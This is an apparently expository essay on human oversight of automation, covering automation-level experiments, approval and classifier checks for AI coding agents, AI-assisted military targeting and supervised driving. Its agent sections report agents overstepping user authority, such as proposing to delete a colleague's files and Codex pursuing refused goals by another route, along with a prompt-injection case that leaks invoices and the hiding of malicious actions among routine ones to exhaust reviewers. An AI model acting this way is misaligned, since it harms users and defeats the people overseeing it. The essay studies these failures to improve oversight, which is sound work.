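Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Neither workload nor performance during failures changed significantly.

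Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In their slides, they had made a similar point about the meta-analysis. They picked out its four most realistic experiments, which used pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel. None of the four had found a loss of situation awareness or of return-to-manual performance, but only three had measured situation awareness and apparently only one had measured return-to-manual performance.

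Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment did not test their claim. In its failure scenarios, a plant valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A more automated aid that is still working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop or give wrong instructions. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between that and performance during failures.

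They also doubted the measurements. The test of situation awareness had operators identify which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real loss. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation.

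The objection about the valve is the most important one for oversight. The equivalent on the hospital ward would be to give doctors a sound treatment program and test how they cope when a patient collapses. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether they would notice the program recommending the wrong drug. The complaint about sample size is also fair, but it applies at least as much to groups of 14 and 16 students. The rise in situation awareness, the nuclear result most damaging to the lumberjack effect, was borderline significant (p = 0.05 in the slides).

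Researchers still disagree about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and reviews three aviation events that do not fit a narrow one. The infusion pump that masks a patient's bleeding is a similar case, because it works as designed but a doctor still needs to intervene. A definition that requires the automation to break or make an error could exclude the situations where people most need to notice a problem.

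### Comparisons across other steps

The largest recent experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), found that more automation worsened performance only in speed. In the experiment, 204 undergraduates controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts without warning.

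Participants whose software acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed than participants with highlighting, but the share they resolved was not significantly different. Because nobody announced the failures, that share is closer to a catch rate than the Berlin measure is. A 12-second delay matters if the aircraft are about to collide, but hardly at all if they are several minutes apart. The participants with highlighting also had to resolve conflicts themselves throughout, so they had more reason to look and more recent practice. Like the 2011 Berlin experiment, this one tested information and action but not recommendation.

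A 2002 experiment described by Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that recommended a response to each fault with one that carried out the response unless the operator vetoed it. People who had used the second aid did better after a complete failure, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The veto period gave them a fixed amount of time to check, whereas users of the first aid could move on as soon as they liked. This difference in time pressure, together with strong practice effects, makes the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that a pause before the machine acts can matter as much as which stage the machine performs.

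In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) looked at the last step before a weapon fires. Twelve pilots flew a simulator, watched a panel of lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found and identified each target, chose a weapon and released it. In another, the pilot controlled the release and the computer did the rest. Pilots followed their flight path more accurately when the computer did everything, but responded faster to the lights and gauges when they controlled the release (3.28 seconds versus 3.81).

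Hancock took this as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. The evidence is indirect, since faster reactions to a gauge don't show that a pilot would stop an attack on the wrong target. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. When it also released the weapon, only one pilot failed to account for the error afterwards. But the researchers had told the pilots that they would have to count the targets correctly destroyed, and each trial lasted six minutes with six targets. Most real supervisors work longer shifts and have less reason to watch.

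*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), a NASA study, did separate all four stages. Forty students cleared aircraft to land while also watching a gauge. Four groups of eight had help with one stage each, and a fifth worked by hand. The help was adaptive, coming on when a participant's performance on the gauge fell and going off when it recovered. For information acquisition, the computer moved a small window around the radar screen and found aircraft. For analysis, it listed the aircraft with their speeds, distances and possible collisions. For decision-making, it ranked them by priority, and for implementation, it completed the second step of each clearance automatically.

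Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapted better to help with finding aircraft and carrying out clearances than to help with analysis and decisions. If they were right, people have difficulty on both sides of the supposed boundary between analysis and choice, and less difficulty when the machine takes over only the physical action. This pattern doesn't fit a ranking in which later stages are always worse for people. In the second trial, participants who had help with implementation did better during their manual periods than people who worked by hand throughout.

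The statistical evidence is weak, however. While the help was on, the advantage of automating implementation was not significant at the usual threshold. Gauge performance was significantly better with help at acquisition or implementation than with help at analysis, but not significantly better than with help at decision-making. The analysis and decision aids also added a table to the screen, which took up attention, and those groups had six aircraft at a time instead of five. The computer never gave wrong help, so the experiment tested how well people adjust to automation that turns on and off, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

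### What would isolate judgement

Most of these experiments compare aids that differ in several functions at once. An aid that acts usually diagnoses and recommends as well, so its users lose several parts of the task. If they then perform badly, the cause could be that they no longer choose, that they no longer practise the actions, or that they have less reason to look at the evidence. Ranking aids by degree of automation does not separate these causes, because all of them fall under "more" automation.

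Some tasks also barely separate analysis from choice. In the Berlin simulator, each diagnosis pointed to a particular repair, and the researchers scored a diagnosis as correct if the participant's first repair order was correct. Accepting the diagnosis was practically the same as choosing the repair. This may be why adding a recommendation made so little difference, and it makes the experiment weak evidence either for or against a boundary. A doctor who learns that a patient has an infection still has to choose among several drugs or decide to wait, so a recommendation would settle much more than it did in the simulator.

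A cleaner test would give two groups the same correct or incorrect assessment, add a recommended action for only one of them, and have everyone carry out the action by hand. It would mainly measure how often people stopped a dangerous error. If 40 per cent of people follow a wrong assessment on its own and 50 per cent follow it when it comes with a recommendation, the test would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The boundary experiments from Berlin had 14 and 16 participants.

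Even that design would test only a limited kind of judgement. The students and pilots in these simulators faced problems whose answers the researchers already knew, such as which valve had failed or which weapon matched a cube. A commander deciding whether an attack is worth the risk to civilians must also weigh one harm against another, and may never learn whether the decision was right. None of these experiments measured whether people give up that kind of judgement when a machine offers them a choice.

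## When the human approves each action

Under an approval arrangement, the machine selects an action and waits for a person to permit it. AI coding agents, which write and run programs on a developer's computer, have made this arrangement familiar. The developer sets a task, such as fixing a bug in a website, and the agent picks a first step, perhaps deleting a folder of old files. If the agent's settings neither allow nor forbid that step, the agent shows the proposed command to the developer, who permits or refuses it. The agent then picks its next step. One session can include hundreds of these cycles.

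Approval looks like the strongest form of oversight over a machine that decides, because nothing happens until the person answers. Anyone who recognises a dangerous action has time to stop it, so the probability of successful intervention, the last factor in the catch rate, is close to 1. The catch rate therefore depends almost entirely on whether people examine the prompt and recognise the danger in it.

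### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured those two factors together in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, but the command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

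Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6 per cent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A human reviewer would have added almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring permission from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

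Testers' refusal rate also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. If testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product, and an agent that interrupts people less is easier to sell. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command wiped the files. Developers protecting their employer's database might refuse more often, although they might also be busier and less aware of being watched. The commands were "clearly dangerous", the easiest kind for a classifier to learn to block. Anthropic also did not report how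 many harmless commands its classifier blocked in these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. However, in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones, which suggests that indiscriminate blocking does not explain its score.

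Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands provide, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

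Even allowing for these problems, refusing 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands does not look like effective oversight. If developers working on their own code refused three times as many, they would still approve most of them.

### Why people reject plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is not very informative, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the requested actions were harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits before starting a task.

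People resist an agent's plans much more than its individual commands, even though plans involve far more judgement. A plan sets out what the agent will build, in what order, and what it will leave alone. This counts against the idea that people stop checking once a machine takes over judgement, because plans should then get the least resistance.

However, users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. They may dislike the design or realise from the plan that their original request left something out. Plans may also contain more to object to than commands do, so users could reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands even if they read both equally carefully. Nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans, so the share that users would catch is unknown.

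Developers' accounts suggest that they look more for departures from what they wanted than for danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The reasons they gave for stepping in included an agent that had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 per cent), a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent), and a risky or destructive command (34 per cent).

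Users also see plans rarely, in ordinary language, and the plans determine what they will get, whereas they see dozens of commands in technical notation, most of them routine. These differences, rather than the stage of automation, could explain the gap. They suggest that people can keep examining a machine's choices when they are few and easy to read, but not that people would recognise a dangerous one.

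### A model of reviewer fatigue

Asking more often can make oversight worse if each question wears down the person who answers it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a simple model. The reviewer's reliability *r*, meaning the probability of stopping a dangerous action, is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

Load is the number of prompts the reviewer has handled, and *C* is the number they can handle before they start to tire. With *C* at 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further prompt, reaching 50% at a load of 50 and its floor of 20% at 65.

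Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous and spread evenly. If the reviewer sees all 100, their average reliability is about 0.56, and they stop between five and six of the dangerous actions. Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only half the actions, including eight of the dangerous ones. The reviewer's average reliability rises to 0.87, and they stop about seven dangerous actions, even though they never see the other two. A filter that halves the reviewer's load in this way improves safety as long as it passes on more than about 64 per cent of the dangerous actions.

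Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge, and used a language model to score the risk of each. With *C* at 25, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of all actions to the reviewer, and 42 per cent of dangerous actions got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that referred 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success.

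All of this is simulation. Turan did not fit the fatigue curve to data from real people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed curve. The model also assumes that the reviewer refuses every dangerous command at the start of a session, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of them early in a session.

If a fresh reviewer catches only 17 per cent of dangerous commands, then showing fewer prompts to eliminate fatigue would raise the catch rate from 5 per cent to 17, and 83 per cent would still get through. But the testers may not have been fresh, since a developer who has clicked through prompts for months will still have that habit at the start of a new session.

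### What the prompt shows

People can read an approval prompt carefully and still lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a developer may see a request to run an ordinary installation script but not what the script will do. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these counts don't measure how often such prompts mislead people.

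A harmless-looking step can also complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the permission request shows that the report contains the raw invoices.

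Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
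| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Giving the volunteers more information cut unsafe approvals considerably, but they took more than twice as long to decide. Arranging the same facts around the consequence of the action may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could plausibly be zero. Every second request the volunteers saw was unsafe, whereas a developer may see hundreds of safe requests between unsafe ones and would have less reason to stay alert.

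Prompts in plain language produced better results in a study of people who do not work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60 per cent of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

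A second group had a model that handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven of the excessive actions, and users approved 46 per cent of them. A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions referred to them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few would mind. Still, the second group's results show that even a filter that refers every excessive action to users cannot protect them if they then approve it.

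### Habit and time pressure

Many developers admit they do not read permission prompts closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third that they skimmed them, and a fifth that they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing.

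Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavier users may hear of more incidents and also face more prompts.

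Records of behaviour over several months show the same tendency, though they concern finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4 per cent in the last, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

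Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers also commented less. But better code would also get fewer comments, and the researchers did not measure whether the agents' code had improved. If it had, some of the drop in scrutiny was reasonable.

### Undoing instead of approving

If an action can be reversed, a person does not have to recognise the danger beforehand. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people save their attention for irreversible ones. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area. The agent can inspect what each command did and reverse it, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end before making them permanent.

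In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task but stayed in a temporary area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less.

The human still has to do the final review, which may be long. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line checking could not keep up with the code that agents write. Some actions also cannot be undone. Once an agent has read a password or sent it to someone, restoring the files does not help, so Zhong and colleagues' system still asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

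Refusing one action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same end in another way. A person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want agents to let people rule out an entire approach as well as a single step.

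### Machine-generated targets

A strike on a person cannot be undone, so checking the target beforehand matters even more. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The military had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

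According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone. One source said that people were often only a "rubber stamp", and typically spent about 20 seconds on a target to make sure it was male. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover summarises reports that the program had marked as many as 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10 per cent.

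The military disputes this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it rejected "outright" the claim that its use of AI was part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, the military said analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law. It also described the software as a tool for managing intelligence, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI.

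The reports rely on anonymous intelligence officers, and nobody outside the military can verify the 20-second reviews or the error rate. The two accounts could both be partly true, because a rule can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on it. The RUSI analysis suggests that if the reviews were that short, the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

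If the check was as reported, what the officer checked was a bigger weakness than how long the check took. Confirming that a target is male can expose an error only when the program has marked a woman. If it has marked the wrong man, the check will almost never catch the error, however long the officer looks. At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 marked in error, and if most of them were men, most of the errors would pass the check.

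Firm evidence about AI-supported targeting in 2026 is scarce. According to The Conversation, Project Maven, the best-known American programme, has supplied targeting used in the Middle East and Ukraine. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed, but the rise does not support the claim that AI makes targeting more precise.

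Critics warned a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Testing that warning would require knowing how long reviewers spend on each target and how many wrong targets they reject, but armed forces rarely publish those figures.

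### How long a check takes

The reported 20 seconds per target is close to the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent on an ordinary prompt about emails and documents. Those volunteers approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw a full log took nearly 39 seconds and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide.

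These times show that even a simple office request can need more than 20 seconds. Checking whether a person is a combatant probably takes far longer, because it requires comparing intelligence from several sources and finding out who else is nearby. However, the times come from very different tasks and do not establish a minimum for reviewing a target.

The number of decisions then determines whether people can check them properly. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 targets take about 206 hours to check. At one hour each, they take 37,000 hours, or roughly 230 eight-hour days for a team of 20. An Israeli intelligence officer, quoted second-hand in The Conversation, said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". A developer who gets a hundred prompts a day has the same problem on a smaller scale, since reviewing them takes 27 minutes at 16 seconds each and more than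 an hour at 39 seconds.

Even a minute of checking is ineffective if the screen lacks the decisive fact. But a commander who sets a quota of targets, or a developer who lets an agent generate hundreds of approval prompts, has already limited how much anyone can check.

### When a classifier replaces the approver

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In October, it announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Low-risk steps, such as reading files or editing those within the project, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a classifier decides whether to allow the action based on the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually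 looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

The classifier can miss actions that go beyond what the user wanted, a weakness that the planted commands did not test. An earlier version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of this kind, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

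Outside researchers found much higher miss rates where permission was ambiguous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved. Across tasks of this kind, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84.

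These figures do not contradict the 89 per cent. Anthropic's testers and classifier faced plainly dangerous commands, whereas 132 of Yang and colleagues' 143 excessive actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A reviewer could apply those rules only by already knowing them, as a person familiar with the project might. When the researchers added the missing limits to the requests, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions.

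The human's most useful remaining role may therefore be to state those limits before the work begins. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is control rather than oversight. People also still judge plans and finished work, and respond when the classifier cannot decide. Some now watch the agent and interrupt it instead of approving each step.

Hardly any human check remains for the errors that the classifier misses. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that the classifier was better than constant approval but pointed out that 11 per cent of the planted commands still got past it. Willison also doubted that any classifier could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary setup instructions tell the agent to fetch a second, malicious package.

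By Anthropic's figures, the change still improves safety. Out of 1,000 commands like the planted ones, the testers would let about 864 through and the classifier about 110. Agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands to do as much harm. But according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so users have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

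Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Developers who leave everything else to the classifier will have little recent practice in reading commands when they do those reviews. Bainbridge described a similar problem among operators who had to take over a process they no longer ran.

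## When the machine acts and the human supervises

When a human supervises, the machine's action goes ahead unless the human steps in. The supervisor therefore has a deadline for intervening, which an approver usually does not have.

### How long a takeover takes

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway towards a broken-down lorry that its sensors have missed. The driver has to notice the lorry, understand that the car is not going to brake, decide whether to brake or swerve, and take over the controls. The takeover succeeds only if

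time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time available

A supervisor takes longer to understand a situation than someone driving by hand. A person with a foot on the pedal knows whether the car is about to brake, but a supervisor has to predict it. Waiting to see what the car does uses up the time available to intervene.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at a screen, and faster when the situation was urgent. When nothing was urgent, the 26 drivers in a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) needed about 2 to 26 seconds to take over.

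A car at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres every second. If the driver then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 79 metres to stop.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 90 m | 169 m |
| 5 seconds | 167 m | 246 m |
| 10 seconds | 333 m | 413 m |
| 26 seconds | 867 m | 946 m |

Most of these experiments timed drivers from when an alert sounded. If the car fails to detect the lorry, no alert sounds, and the driver also needs time to notice the problem. Drivers can also touch the controls before they are able to control the car well. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

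### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

Bainbridge noted that people cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour, and a reliable machine makes watching even harder. Suppose a car would crash once every 10,000 miles if nobody intervened. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has to prevent a crash about once a year, with no warning and only a few seconds to act. On almost all trips, looking at a phone does no harm, so the driver comes to believe it is safe. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, the driver has to intervene only about once in eight years and has even less reason to watch.

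Early research suggested that automation leaves drivers with much less to do. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, and with systems that also steer. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 on average when driving manually, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. They completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a dashboard screen when the car steered as when they drove manually, but only 12 per cent more with cruise control alone, probably because a person who steers has to look at the road every few seconds.

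Automation leaves drivers with spare attention. De Winter and colleagues found that automation could improve situation awareness when drivers had a reason to look for objects around them, but made it worse when they did something unrelated to driving.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies of Level 2 systems, where the driver has to keep watching, with 1,482 participants in total. The table gives the change from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

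| Measure | Change with automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Other activities, real roads only | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Supervising a Level 2 car therefore seems to take about as much mental effort as driving it, but drivers look at the road less. The two reviews disagree about workload partly because the earlier one relied on drivers' own ratings and included cars that let drivers stop watching the road. The result for glances is the most reliable of the three, because Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the studies of workload and other activities but not in those of glances.

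Drivers who look away may still notice a hazard, so these figures can't be converted into the share of hazards that drivers catch. Most participants also had an experimenter in the car, and people driving alone may look away more.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The account below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

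| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
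| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers |

The failure began with perception. Each time the software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The engineers' choices about braking made things worse. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second. The engineers intended this to prevent violent stops after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

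The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. On an earlier pass along the same road, one look lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The average takeover time of 2.7 seconds falls within that range, so even an attentive operator might have had little time to spare.

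Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

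The NTSB called long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. This does not excuse an operator for watching television at work, but Uber's safety plan depended on operators monitoring the automation, a task people were known to do badly, and the company seldom checked whether they were doing it.

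Uber later put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Engineers also phased out the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

### Tesla's supervised driving system

Millions of ordinary drivers now have a job similar to the Uber operator's, but without the training. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and follow a route, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. FSD relies on cameras alone, and sun glare or dust can blind them.

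The US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's FSD performs when its cameras have poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that an update to its detection software might have affected three of the nine.

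Electrek reported that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency is also investigating traffic violations with FSD engaged, mostly at intersections. By Electrek's count in March, that investigation covered 58 incidents, including cars that ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. In November, Hill and Parkinson drew on federal filings to report further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026), although a system being engaged does not prove that it caused a crash.

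A Level 2 driver has to know whether the car can detect what is ahead. Tesla could reply that the driver should be watching anyway and can see glare or fog without a warning. But a driver wearing sunglasses may see the vehicle ahead clearly and assume that the car detects it too. When the car fails to slow down, the driver may have already lost most of the time available to take over.

### The dispute over Level 3

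A Level 3 car lets the driver look away, but the driver has to take over when the car signals. UN Regulation No. 157, which European countries and Japan apply, sets the conditions for such cars on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. The car must monitor whether the driver is available. After signalling, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

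Few people have such a car. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and in late 2024 German regulators approved it for speeds up to 95 km/h. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave the system out of the revised S-Class, citing weak demand and high costs.

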